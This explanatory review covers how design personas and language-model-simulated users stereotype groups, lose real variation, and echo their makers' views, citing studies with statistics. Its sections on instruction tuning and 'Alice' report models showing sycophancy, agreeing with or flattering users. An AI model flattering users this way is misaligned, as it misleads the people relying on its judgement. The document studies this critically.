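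The third position is that designers should counter stereotyping. Turner and Turner list several ways to do this, including writing personas in pairs and teaching designers the social science of stereotypes, but they found at best patchy evidence that these work. Marsden and Pröbster suggest giving each persona several social identities. If a persona is a software developer, a woman and a Turkish migrant, no single stereotype covers her, and some of the stereotypes about these groups conflict.

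To try this out, they interviewed nine women who worked in information technology in Germany and broke the interviews into about 300 short notes. In a workshop with other women in the field, they grouped the notes into six "nuanced identities" to base personas on. The trial was qualitative, and it doesn't establish that designers stereotype the resulting personas less.

### Abby's habits and Abby's photograph

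Another approach is to describe the habits that matter for the design, so that nobody has to infer them from a demographic group. GenderMag, short for Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier, is a method for finding features of software that work badly for people with certain habits. It draws on research in which men and women differed, on average, in five of them. Two of its personas, Abby and Tim, are at opposite ends:

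| Habit | Abby | Tim |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for using technology | What she can accomplish with it | Interest in the technology itself |
| Gathering information | Builds a full picture before starting | Follows the first promising lead and backtracks if it fails |
| Confidence with computers | Lower | Higher |
| Attitude to risk | Cautious | More willing to take risks |
| Trying out unfamiliar features | Less likely | More likely |

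The personas Abby and Tim do the same job in the same town and are equally comfortable with mathematics and familiar technology. Two other personas, Patricia and Patrick, have identical habits, to show that sex doesn't determine habits. A team goes through a task in the software step by step, asking what one of these personas would do. Abby's description covers whether she would click an unfamiliar button, so the team doesn't have to guess from her sex. Hill and colleagues report that teams at three American companies found gender-inclusiveness problems in 25 per cent of the features they examined.

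Readers can still apply a stereotype to the habits themselves. Hill and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people thought the personas with habits more common among men were more competent, although the designers had written all the personas to be equally competent. A team may also see Abby's photograph, which shows a young white woman, and conclude that women in general use software as she does.

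Hill and colleagues tested whether more photographs would reduce stereotyping. They kept Abby's description the same but gave some participants a version with four portraits, of men as well as women, and a footnote explaining that Abby stood for anyone with similar habits. The 86 participants were 14 software professionals in Germany and 72 people, mostly students, at an American university. Forty-two participants received the original version and 44 received the new one. Thirty-nine of those at the American university used Abby to evaluate a word processor feature, while others only read about her. All participants then rated her on seven-point scales for traditionally feminine and masculine traits, warmth and competence.

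The number of photographs made no significant difference to these ratings. Hill and colleagues suggest that there was little stereotyping to reduce, because Abby's feminine and masculine scores were both lower than those of real people in other studies. But Abby's feminine score was 0.9 points above her masculine one (4.5 against 3.6), compared with 0.1 points for real women (5.0 against 4.9), so by this measure readers saw her as more typically feminine than real women. However, her description includes low confidence and a dislike of risk, so a careful reader with no stereotypes might also give her a low masculine score.

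Participants also named friends who were like Abby and friends who were not. Among the friends unlike her, 37 per cent were women in the group with four photographs and 26 per cent in the group with one. This 11-point gap could easily be chance, although Hill and colleagues report it as highly significant (p = 0.001). The standard deviations across participants were 45 and 33 percentage points, so with 44 and 42 people in the groups, the standard error of the difference is about 8.5 points. A real difference would suggest that the extra photographs made people less inclined to think of women in general as Abbys. Hill and colleagues found no significant difference for friends who were like Abby.

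The extra photographs did no obvious harm. In the evaluation sessions, participants referred to Abby in 34 per cent of their conversational turns, compared with 10 per cent in an earlier study of other personas, and the versions with one and four photographs did not differ significantly. Hill and colleagues also tracked the eyes of the 14 German participants, who looked at the photographs for about two seconds out of more than two minutes, and no longer at four than at one. The change may have been too small to matter, especially as both versions still called the persona "Abby" and "she".

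### Personas that a model writes

When a language model writes a persona, it supplies the name, job and troubles. In *Deus Ex Machina and Personas from Large Language Models*, Salminen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had the June 2023 version of GPT-4 write 450 personas of people addicted to alcohol, opioids, gambling, online shopping or social media. A third of the prompts specified a man, a third a woman, and a third neither. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show where to look for stereotypes.

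When the prompt didn't specify a persona's sex, GPT-4 produced exactly as many men as women, and it gave the personas 201 different jobs. But the men were more likely to be construction workers and software developers, and the women to be nurses, event planners and baristas. Social media addiction was most common among the youngest personas, and alcohol addiction among those aged 55 to 64. These age patterns may reflect real differences, but Salminen and colleagues did not compare the personas with addiction statistics.

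About 86 per cent of the personas appeared to be American, although no prompt mentioned a country. Salminen and colleagues inferred this from the personas' names, using a program that guesses where a person comes from, so the figure is better evidence that GPT-4 mostly generated names common in the United States than that it generated personas who lived there.

Human readers noticed little of this. Five health professionals rated 30 of the personas, and their average score for stereotyping was 2.98 on a scale from 1 to 7. Four researchers on the team, who together rated the whole collection, gave lower scores. The method probably explains part of the result, because a persona who is a woman and a nurse is plausible by herself. The pattern appears only when someone counts the jobs of hundreds of men and women, and a design team that generates five personas has too few to see it.

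The experts did catch one mistake. Natalia Thompson's persona described her joy at adopting a baby boy and later said she had postpartum depression, which the experts understood as a condition that follows childbirth. GPT-4 had apparently added a problem common in stories about new mothers without accounting for the adoption.

*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared model-written identities with people's own accounts of themselves. The study asked 126 Americans six questions, such as "Please describe your average day", and put the same questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. Each model answered as a counterpart of every participant at four levels of detail, from race alone to a profile with age, sex, occupation, country of birth and relationship status. This produced 1,512 personas.

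One participant, a Black woman in her early fifties who managed engineering projects, wrote about bringing up five children alone, volunteering as an advocate for patients, and spending too much time in doctors' offices. Given her full profile, GPT-4o wrote about resilience and often being the only woman and person of colour in the room. It wrote about gospel music, jazz and quilting for her counterparts when it had less information.

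To see whether this was typical, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues looked for words that distinguished each racial group from the White personas. For each word they calculated:

z = (log-odds of the word in the group's texts − log-odds in the White personas' texts) ÷ standard error

The log-odds compare how often the word occurs with how often all other words occur, adjusted for how common the word is overall. A word counts as distinctive if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The distinctive words for Black personas included "resilience", "jazz" and "Atlanta"; for Hispanic personas, "abuela" and "salsa"; and for Asian personas, "immigrant" and "kimchi". The human participants' distinctive words were mostly more ordinary, such as "career" and "friends" for Black participants and "student" and "games" for Asian participants.

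Part of this contrast comes from the set-up. A model given only a person's race has little else to write about, whereas participants could draw on their whole lives and had no instruction to write as members of a group. But the emphasis on race persisted when the models had the full profile, so missing information cannot be the only cause. Much of the language was also flattering, which makes the stereotypes harder to notice. The researchers collected the last answers in April 2025, and newer models have since replaced all three.

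### Written by outsiders

Training text may explain why a model concentrates on whatever makes a group different. A blind woman who reviews a kettle online has no reason to mention that she is blind, so a model trained on her review cannot connect her writing with blindness. Text that contains the word "blind" is often about blind people, and sighted people wrote much of it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) that a simulated user will therefore tend to resemble an outsider's idea of the group. They call this "misportrayal".

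Wang and colleagues tested the argument with 3,200 participants, 16 identities and four models available in 2023, including GPT-4. For each identity, some participants answered questions as themselves, while others who did not share the identity answered as they imagined someone with it would. The researchers then measured whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or the imitators'. They used six measures of similarity with each model, giving 24 comparisons for each identity and question.

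The first question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. On two political questions, this was true in 32 of 48 comparisons for a non-binary person and 27 for a person with impaired vision, but only 15 for a White person. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 wrote as a person with impaired vision and mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

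The result for White people supports the explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans rarely mention their own race, so other people may have written much of the text that mentions it, but they did not check the training data. The six measures also overlap, so 18 out of 24 is weaker evidence than 18 separate experiments would be. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, a question on which members and outsiders gave similar answers anyway.

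Names offer another test, because writers sign their work with a name much more often than with a racial label. When Wang and colleagues replaced "a Black man" in the prompt with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the answers often moved closer to those of Black participants. The same change helped less for White men and women. Names help set off stereotypes on persona posters, but in a persona prompt a name may produce a less stereotyped answer than a group label would.

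Some researchers add identities to their prompts only to get a wider range of reactions to a product. Wang and colleagues also tried star signs, personality types and short everyday biographies for this purpose. With all four models, these prompts produced at least as many distinct answers as prompts that specified race, sex, age or disability. A team that only wants ideas can therefore leave out the demographic labels. But even star signs worked well with one model, so a wide range of answers doesn't show that the answers are accurate.

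Wang and colleagues expected misportrayal to persist in newer models as long as developers train them mainly to predict online text. They made no claim about other kinds of training, such as training on text that identifies its authors. They took their measurements in the summer of 2023, so the results can't establish how current models behave.

### Measuring caricature

A simulated user should sometimes sound different from the model's usual voice, or the persona would be pointless. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines caricature by two criteria, to help tell it from a useful difference. *Individuation* is whether one can distinguish the persona's answers from those of a default persona. *Exaggeration* is how far the simulation "amplifies persona–topic features", in the wording of *Shachi* (2025), a simulation framework that includes CoMPosT among its tests.

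The answer about pictures of the border illustrates both. It has high individuation because it is easy to distinguish from an answer without a persona. It also spends much of its length on eyesight, although the topic is immigration. A program can detect this by converting texts into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and checking whether the answer is closer to typical text about the persona or about the topic.

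Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's simulations were highly susceptible to caricature when they portrayed political and marginalised groups or discussed general, uncontroversial topics. A general topic perhaps gives the model little to discuss except the persona. Their method for measuring caricature is cheap to run because it doesn't require human answers. But a good score means only that a simulation isn't exaggerated by the model's own standards, and the simulation may still be wrong about the people it represents.

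### Personas with unusual combinations

A stereotype does the most damage when the person is an exception to it. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) call a persona "incongruous" if one of its traits makes another less likely in survey data, as with a political liberal who wants more military spending. Each such combination may be uncommon, but many people have at least one. In a Pew Research Center survey of Americans, 44.5 per cent of those who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most closely associated with the other side.

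Liu and colleagues created personas by pairing an opinion from Pew surveys with a demographic label (liberal or conservative, Black or White, male or female), and had seven models write statements that such a person would make. They then used GPT-4 to classify each statement as supporting the persona's opinion or the opposite one, and its classifications closely matched those of human raters on a sample. The table shows the average percentage of statements that supported the persona's opinion.

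| Subject of the opinion | Opinion only | With a label that makes it more likely | With a label that makes it less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The prompt always stated the opinion, so the models had no gap to fill. About one in twelve political statements supported the wrong side when the prompt gave no label, compared with almost one in four when the label made the opinion unlikely. The models were evidently following the label at the expense of the stated opinion, much as GPT-4 did with Natalia's adoption.

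Liu and colleagues also measured caricature, and found that the personas with unlikely combinations scored lower on exaggeration (0.114 against 0.146). This result fits the recommendation by Cheng and colleagues to describe personas in more than one dimension, and Marsden and Pröbster recommend much the same to designers. However, although these personas were less exaggerated, the models also expressed their opinions less reliably.

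All seven models are now old. GPT-3.5, the best of them, supported the stated opinion at least 98 per cent of the time on race and gender, whatever the label, though its support fell from 100 to 83.5 per cent on politics. Newer models follow instructions more reliably, so they may have little trouble with an opinion that the prompt states outright.

Language models still have to infer the opinions that a profile leaves out. In Suchecki and Florès's simulation of a European survey, the answers of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash depended far more on the respondents' profiles than the real answers did. A model that relies so heavily on the profile will tend to give a churchgoing farmer the views typical of churchgoers and farmers. If her view on the question being studied is unusual, a researcher will probably have to ask her to find out.

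## Averages and lost variation

In 1950 the United States Air Force took about 130 body measurements of each of several thousand pilots and other flying personnel. Gilbert Daniels, the project's scientist, then searched the records for an average man. In *The "Average Man"?* (Daniels, 1952), he used ten measurements that matter for clothing and counted a man as average on one of them if he was within roughly 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. (Standard deviation is the usual measure of spread around the mean.) This definition was generous enough that between 24 and 42 per cent of the men met it on any one measurement.

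Of the 4,063 men in the sample, 1,055 were of average height, and 302 of those also had an average chest. Only 28 of those 302 were also average in sleeve length, crotch height and torso circumference. Two men remained after nine measurements, and neither was average on the tenth. If the measurements had been unrelated, only about six men, rather than 28, would have been average on the first five. Tall men tend to have long arms, so a man who is average on one measurement is more likely to be average on others, but the connection is too weak for any of the men to be average on all ten.

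Even for a single measurement, Daniels advised designing for a range. A doorway the height of the average man would make every taller man stoop, but one 6 feet 1 inch high would let 95 per cent of the men walk through upright.

The finding has become a standard argument against design personas. List Apart's *Beware the Cut ‘n’ Paste Persona* uses it to argue that personas are "meaningless averages". According to the article, the Air Force designed planes around its pilots' averages on 140 body dimensions, and not one pilot fitted the seat. Daniels's analysis was about clothing, although he expected much the same result for cockpit measurements.

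Cooper ruled out averages too, so the criticism applies mainly to personas built from the most common answer to every question. But any persona represents many people as one, so it cannot show how much they differ. If Kathleen would pay $300 for a rear-seat screen, the parents she represents might all pay about $300, or half might pay $600 and the rest nothing. A company would set a different price in each case.

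### How many personas to create

A team can show more of the differences among users by creating more personas, but most teams create very few. Salminen, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Creating More Personas Improves Representation of Demographically Diverse Populations*, reviewed 51 research articles that described persona projects. The researchers created one to five personas in 37 of them, and never more than ten in any. Textbooks usually recommend fewer than ten so that the set stays manageable, but Salminen and colleagues found no study showing that teams cannot cope with more.

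The researchers tested the effect of the number of personas using data on 246 million views of an international news organisation's YouTube videos, by people in 172 countries and regions. Automatic Persona Generation starts from a table of how often each demographic group, such as Danish women aged 45 to 54, watched each video. It finds a chosen number of viewing patterns in the table, picks one demographic group to represent each pattern, and gives that group a name and a face. They used it to produce sets of 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 personas.

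| Personas in the set | Age groups appearing for the first time |
|---|---|
| 5 | 18–24 and 25–34 |
| 10 | 35–44 |
| 20 | 45–54 |
| 40 | 13–17 and 55–64 |
| 80 | 65 and over |
| 160 | None (all seven are already present) |

A team with the usual five personas would therefore have had no persona over 34. Countries with smaller audiences also appeared only in larger sets. Germany, Brazil and Kenya first had a persona in the set of 40, and France, Norway and Denmark in the set of 160. Adding personas did not consistently improve the balance of men and women, presumably because YouTube's data has only two values for gender, which a small set can already balance.

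The personas' demographics were still moving closer to the audience's when the set reached 160 personas. The number of distinct ages, genders and countries grew fastest, in proportion, between the sets of 20 and 40, so Salminen and colleagues suggest 40 as a benchmark for a worldwide audience. This is a rough guide at best, because it depends on the set sizes they happened to try and counts a new country as the same gain as a new age group. It also covers only demographics, and a set that includes every age and country could still omit an important need. The researchers propose search filters to make large sets usable, so that a designer can find, for example, young American women interested in the arts. They did not test whether designers make better decisions with 40 personas than with five.

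### The right mean from the wrong people

A set of simulated users doesn't have to be small, because a model can answer as a thousand different people. But the answers may still be too much alike. Suppose a company asks 100 customers to rate two proposed features, voice control and automatic backup, from 1 (hate it) to 5 (love it). For each feature, 20 customers give each rating, and customers' opinions of the two features are unrelated. The company also simulates 100 customers, of whom 25 rate both features 2, 50 rate both 3, and 25 rate both 4.

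| | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of each feature | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Customers who hate voice control (1) | 20 | 0 |
| Correlation between the two ratings | 0 | 1 |
| Customers who like one feature (4–5) and dislike the other (1–2) | 32 | 0 |

The simulation matches both means exactly, but it has half the real spread and leaves out the fifth of customers who hate voice control. It also suggests that customers want either both features or neither, so the company might sell the features only as a bundle, even though 32 of the 100 customers like one and dislike the other.

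Correcting the spread of the ratings would not necessarily correct the correlation between them. If 20 simulated customers gave each rating but each customer still rated both features the same, the mean, the standard deviation and the number who hate voice control would all be right, but the correlation would still be 1.

### How much a persona can predict

In the simulation above, the simulated people's answers might be too uniform because the model relies on a few attributes in the persona prompt. How useful those attributes are depends on how closely real people's answers follow them. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured this for ten collections of subjective judgements, such as how toxic a tweet is or how polite an email is. Each collection included some facts about the raters, usually demographics and sometimes attitudes or habits. Regressions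 estimated that these attributes explained at most 10.6 per cent of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in any collection's ratings. In an American election survey, by contrast, attributes of this kind explained 72 per cent of the variance in presidential votes.

Suppose the attributes explain 10 per cent of the variance in some judgement. A linear prediction gives each attribute a weight and adds up the results, and the best one uses the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. For that prediction, the share of variance explained is the square of its correlation with the real answers:

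correlation = √0.10 ≈ 0.32

No other weights can give a better prediction. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a prediction this good will identify which of two people gave the higher rating about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

The limit comes from the attributes, because people who share them disagree. Say two women have the same age, job, income and politics, and one rates a tweet 2 for toxicity while the other rates it 5. A model given only these attributes and the tweet cannot predict which woman gave which rating. A more capable model might estimate the average rating of such women more accurately, but it would still lack the information that distinguishes these two. To raise the limit, a researcher has to find attributes more closely related to the question.

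The 0.32 limit applies only to linear predictions. The regression gives each attribute a fixed effect, so it would miss an effect of age that exists only among women, and Hu and Collier call it a "weak baseline" for this reason. Their percentages are also shares of the total variance, which includes differences between the texts that readers' attributes could not explain. In the largest collection, the text accounted for 24 per cent of the variance and the attributes for 10.6 per cent. The attributes therefore explained about 14 per cent of the variance among people rating the same text, which would raise the limit to 0.37.

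Even so, none of the models that Hu and Collier tested did better than the regression. On questions from the election survey, the best model captured about 81 per cent of the variance that the regression could explain. When the attributes explained less than 10 per cent of the variance, adding the persona often didn't improve the models' predictions. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may come closer to matching the regression.

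The same arithmetic implies that predicted answers vary less than real ones. The best linear prediction gives everyone with the same attributes the same answer, so its standard deviation is 0.32 times that of the real answers. A simulation can restore the full spread by adding random differences between people, but its correlation with their real answers then falls from 0.32 to 0.10. When attributes predict answers this weakly, a researcher has to choose between realistic variation and the highest possible individual accuracy.

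### From ChatGPT 3.5 to GPT-6.1

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, ran one of the first large tests of variation. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 the profiles of 7,530 Americans from the 2016 and 2020 national election surveys and compared its ratings of 11 social and political groups, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with those people's own ratings. The averages were fairly close, but the gap between each partisan's ratings of their own party and the other one had a standard deviation of 31.4 points among real people and 16.1 among simulated ones.

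An error like this could leave a survey planned from simulated data with far too few people. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether the gap between the ratings of the two parties has grown since 2012. The number of people needed is proportional to the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the expected change. The change was 7.8 points in the real data and 12.5 in the simulated data. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, the researcher would need 129 people based on the real data, but only 16 based on the simulated data. A survey of 16 real people would have only about a 15 per cent chance of detecting the change.

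Bisbee and colleagues also used regressions to estimate how attributes such as age and education related to each rating. In the simulated data, 48 per cent of these estimates differed significantly from the real ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. The study used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now obsolete, so it mainly shows how researchers discovered the problem.

Later models still give less varied answers than people do. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared the standard deviation of simulated and human answers to each question in four datasets. For the median question, the simulated standard deviation was 0.63 times the human one with GPT-4.1, 0.58 times with GPT-4.1-mini, and 0.49 times with a smaller model trained on the results of social science experiments. GPT-4.1's average answers followed the human averages quite well, with a correlation of 0.77, so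 checking only the averages would have missed the narrow spread. In the fourth dataset the ratio was 0.99, but this came from only four questions, which the original GPT-3 had answered for *Out of One, Many*.

In Ahn and colleagues' data, the attributes limited what the models could predict, but the models also fell short of that limit. In two of the datasets, a regression using the same records as the personas explained 9 and 15 per cent of how people's answers differed from the average, while the models explained 4 and 5 per cent. Unlike the models, the regression could learn from other people's answers to the same questions. The unexplained part was not mostly noise. In one dataset people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61 per cent of the variance in how they differed from the average was stable.

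Those studies used a different persona prompt for each person. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, instead repeated each prompt. They gave GPT-4o 100 combinations of a persona and an opinion question, 50 times each. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57 of the combinations. They attribute this lack of variation partly to instruction tuning.

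Giving the same answer every time isn't necessarily a mistake if the persona is a single person, because real people also tend to repeat themselves. But Jang and colleagues described each persona by six attributes, including age, race and party. Many Americans fit each description, and they disagree with each other. That disagreement disappears when the model always gives the same answer.

The most recent measurements include a model from the autumn of 2026. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) simulated American respondents from their demographics, party and ideology. One survey covered climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The table shows the simulated results as multiples of the human ones, so 1 is a perfect match.

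| | Qwen3.8 | Gemma 4 | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between answers on different subjects | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Standard deviation within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Variance explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

GPT-6.1-Sol, the most capable of the three models, was the furthest from the human results on every measure. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it answered all the questions in a single call, which may have made its answers more consistent, while the other two answered each question separately. But all three models made the same kind of error as the simulation of the two features. Many real people want both climate action and lower taxes, but the simulated people mostly followed their party on every issue. The large gap between the parties also widens the overall spread, which can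 hide the lack of variation within each party.

Free-text answers can look more varied than they are. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of survey respondents who use language models to write their answers, compared replies to a question about how drone operators should handle personal data. The typical model-written reply mentioned four themes, and the typical human reply mentioned one. But the model-written replies were more alike in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.535 compared with 0.347 for the human ones. A team that reads only a few model-written replies might notice how much each one covers and miss how similar they are to each other.

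### Raising the temperature

*Temperature* is a setting that changes the model's probabilities before the software draws an answer. If one answer is normally *a* times as likely as another, at temperature T it is a^(1/T) times as likely, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Raising it has little effect when the model strongly favours one answer. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, it chose A in all 200 calls. On some tasks of this kind, the leading answer was more than a million times as likely as the next one. At a temperature of 2, the highest that OpenAI allowed, it would still be about 1,000 times as likely. A 70–30 split would need a temperature near 17.

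Where a higher temperature does add variation, it adds the wrong kind. The variance of a simulated population's answers has two parts:

total variance = variance between the personas' average answers + average variance of each persona's repeated answers

Raising the temperature mainly increases the second part. In the example of the two features, it would lower the correlation between the ratings, but only because the same simulated customer might love automatic backup when first asked and hate it when asked again.

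Bang and colleagues measured this inconsistency. In one of their surveys, real people answered the same questions ten days apart and switched sides of the scale in 8.1 per cent of cases. Respondents simulated with Qwen3.8 switched in 15 to 18 per cent of cases when the researchers used common remedies, including a higher temperature, longer life stories and an instruction saying that real people often hold mixed views. When the researchers made the simulated respondents as consistent as real people, the excessive correlations returned.

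### Asking for the whole distribution

Another option is to estimate the distribution of answers directly instead of simulating individuals. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, in a single call and without a persona, what percentage of the population would choose each answer to a survey question, and compared its estimates with the pooled answers of 100 personas. To match the real Pew Research Center survey, 46 per cent of the personas' answers would have had to move to a different option, compared with 22 per cent of the directly estimated distribution. On the 25 questions where the direct estimates were least accurate, they were still closer to the survey than the personas were, with 34 per cent having to move compared with 49 per cent.

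This method works well when a team only needs to know how opinion divides on one question, but it provides no simulated people to question further. Separate estimates for voice control and automatic backup might show that a fifth of customers hate each feature, but not whether the same customers hate both.

When a researcher needs an answer from each persona, Jang and colleagues suggest randomly varying the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the error from 46 to 36 per cent. The simulated differences between Democrats and Republicans also followed the real ones more closely, so the added variation wasn't just noise. It remains unexplained why the order of the options should change a persona's opinion, and a researcher may not want to rely on this effect.

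### Correcting the answers with real data

*Reweighting* counts some personas' answers more heavily than others, so that the totals match known results. It can help when the simulation contains the right kinds of people in the wrong proportions, but it cannot add people who are missing. No simulated customer hated voice control, so no choice of weights can make that view appear in the totals. In Bang and colleagues' tests with Qwen3.8, reweighting left both the correlations between answers and the consistency of each persona almost unchanged.

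*Calibration* changes the answers themselves. If too few simulated people choose the lowest rating, for example, the researcher moves some low ratings down until the totals match a real survey. This can fix the mean, the spread and the share of minority answers on each question. However, after Bang and colleagues calibrated the totals, Qwen3.8's answers on different subjects were still 1.5 times as strongly correlated as real people's, and Gemma 4's were 2.4 times as strongly correlated. Calibration also requires real answers to the questions, which a team using simulated users to avoid a survey won't have.

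Training the model further on human answers has had mixed results. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had trained on people's earlier survey answers. The spread of its answers rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the spread in human answers, but it became worse at predicting how particular people would differ from the average. Adding random variation to a simulation can be expected to cause some loss of this kind. But the model's average answers also became less accurate, with the typical error rising from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale, so the training evidently did other damage.

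Bang and colleagues' remedy gives each persona lasting differences from others in the same party. Their program randomly assigns each one a level of interest in politics, a set of values, and opinions, such as a noticeably more conservative view on taxes than most people with similar general politics hold. Personas with little interest in politics depart from their party more often, as political scientists have found real people do. The program then makes each persona's answers more consistent and calibrates the totals to published results by party.

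With Qwen3.8, this reduced the error in the correlations to 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative whose personas were equally consistent. Two samples of real people differed by 1.10 on the same measure. Adding hobbies and routines to the prompts instead of political differences gave an error of 2.10, so the improvement did not come from longer descriptions. With GPT-6.1-Sol, the method did better than the alternatives when the researchers calibrated only the overall totals, but not when they also used results by party.

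The added opinions are random, so they make the population more realistic without making the simulation of any particular respondent more accurate. They also have no useful effect on subjects the prompt doesn't name. To use the method for voice control and automatic backup, the company would have to specify in advance how much its customers disagree about each.

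## Designers and models that answer as themselves

Bang and colleagues' program filled in simulated people's missing opinions at random. A designer who has to decide what Kathleen thinks of voice control can more easily give her the designer's own opinion, an error Cooper called self-referential design. A programmer who never loses files may write a persona who doesn't lose them either, and someone who hates talking to machines may give the persona the same dislike. A team that has already decided to build voice control may write a persona who has always wanted it, but her approval is not evidence that customers want it.

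Oudshoorn, Rommes and Stienstra described the habit in *Configuring the User as Everybody* (2004), a study of two projects to build electronic communication networks, one public and one commercial. The designers meant to serve everybody but often took their own skills and preferences as a guide, which favoured men who liked technology. Floyd, Jones and Twidale (2008) raised a similar concern that personas can reflect the design ideas of the people who write them.

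A language model can introduce this error into a designer's personas. *Conversational AI-Powered Design* (Kocaballi, 2023) describes a designer who was planning a voice assistant for people working from home and asked ChatGPT for five personas. The descriptions already mentioned voice assistants, so he asked for versions without any technological solution. When he then asked ChatGPT to add the personas' use of technology, all five were looking for a voice assistant. The idea presumably came from his first request, so if he had interviewed these personas, their answers would have reflected his own plan.

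### What instruction tuning rewards

A careful designer can keep the plan out of the prompt, but training also shapes the model's answers. In a common form of instruction tuning, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer then trains the model to make answers like the chosen ones more probable. Raters tend to prefer answers that are informed, well organised and polite. Many also like answers that agree with them, which can teach a model *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them.

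The persona prompt comes after all this. It changes the subject and the tone of voice, but the model still produces every word from the probabilities it learned in training. If training has made "That sounds great" a likely reply to a proposal, it will probably remain likely when the model is playing Kathleen.

### Alice likes every idea

In *She was useful, but a bit too optimistic* (Deep, Bharadhidasan and Kocaballi, 2025), eight professional designers worked with Alice, a simulated restaurant owner. GPT-4 wrote her description and played her, speaking aloud with the "umms" and pauses the researchers had asked for. The designers interviewed Alice about her business, discussed ideas with her and showed her sketches of an app.

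One designer asked whether a two-hour session on organic farming would bring in more customers. Alice replied that it "could be really effective" and didn't mention staff or costs. Another suggested a game or a loyalty scheme to get customers to return their packaging, and Alice responded enthusiastically. When a third asked how she would fund an expansion, she gave general suggestions about outside investment. Four of the eight designers complained that she found everything feasible. One of them said that real users give a lot of negative feedback when they test a product, which is often very helpful.

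Nobody asked real restaurant owners the same questions, so the study can't show how overoptimistic Alice was. Real people are also polite about a stranger's ideas, and "do you think this will help you gain more customers?" invites a yes. But an owner who has run evening events would probably have brought up staffing.

Deep and colleagues attribute the optimism to sycophancy, and note that OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after users complained of flattery. They suggest asking the persona for costs and risks, or telling it to play devil's advocate. This may well remind a designer of a problem, but a model told to object will probably object to good ideas too. Its objections are therefore no better evidence of what restaurant owners think than its praise was.

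### Agreeing, and disagreeing at the wrong time

An agreeable simulated user may also drop its original question when the assistant changes the subject. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,000 conversations in which the simulated user first asked a factual question, such as who sang "I'm a Nut". The assistant said it wasn't sure and proposed another topic, such as unusual musical instruments. When GPT-4o simulated the user, its next message kept to the original question in 71 per cent of conversations. The study did not measure how often real people would do the same.

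Some newer models disagree more than real users do. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) had five models write the user's next message in real ChatGPT conversations where the assistant had challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs. The table shows how often that message doubted or disputed what the assistant had said, leaving out users who didn't reply.

| | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
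|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Only Haiku disputed less than real people. The Claude models answered only about 200 of the roughly 1,800 conversations, so their figures are less certain. Luna's pattern is the strangest, because it disputed an assistant that agreed with the user as often as one that didn't.

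These results are compatible with the designers' experience with Alice. GPT-4 is a much older model, and a model can't check whether a proposal for a loyalty scheme is correct. In Huang's conversations, the assistant often made a factual claim, and Luna's replies depended heavily on whether it was right.

### Knowing too much

A second model judged whether each position the assistant took was correct. When the assistant endorsed a correct belief, Luna disputed it 16 per cent of the time. When the assistant endorsed an incorrect one, Luna disputed it 58 per cent of the time, even though the user it was simulating held that belief. Real users disputed correct beliefs 7 per cent of the time and incorrect ones 12 per cent.

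In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, because the fall takes forever and the hole evaporates first. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the object cross. The real user then repeated the argument. Luna, writing as the same user, objected that the argument failed because the infinite time came from the choice of coordinates. Luna corrected the user's own claim in 10 of 20 such conversations, while no real user did.

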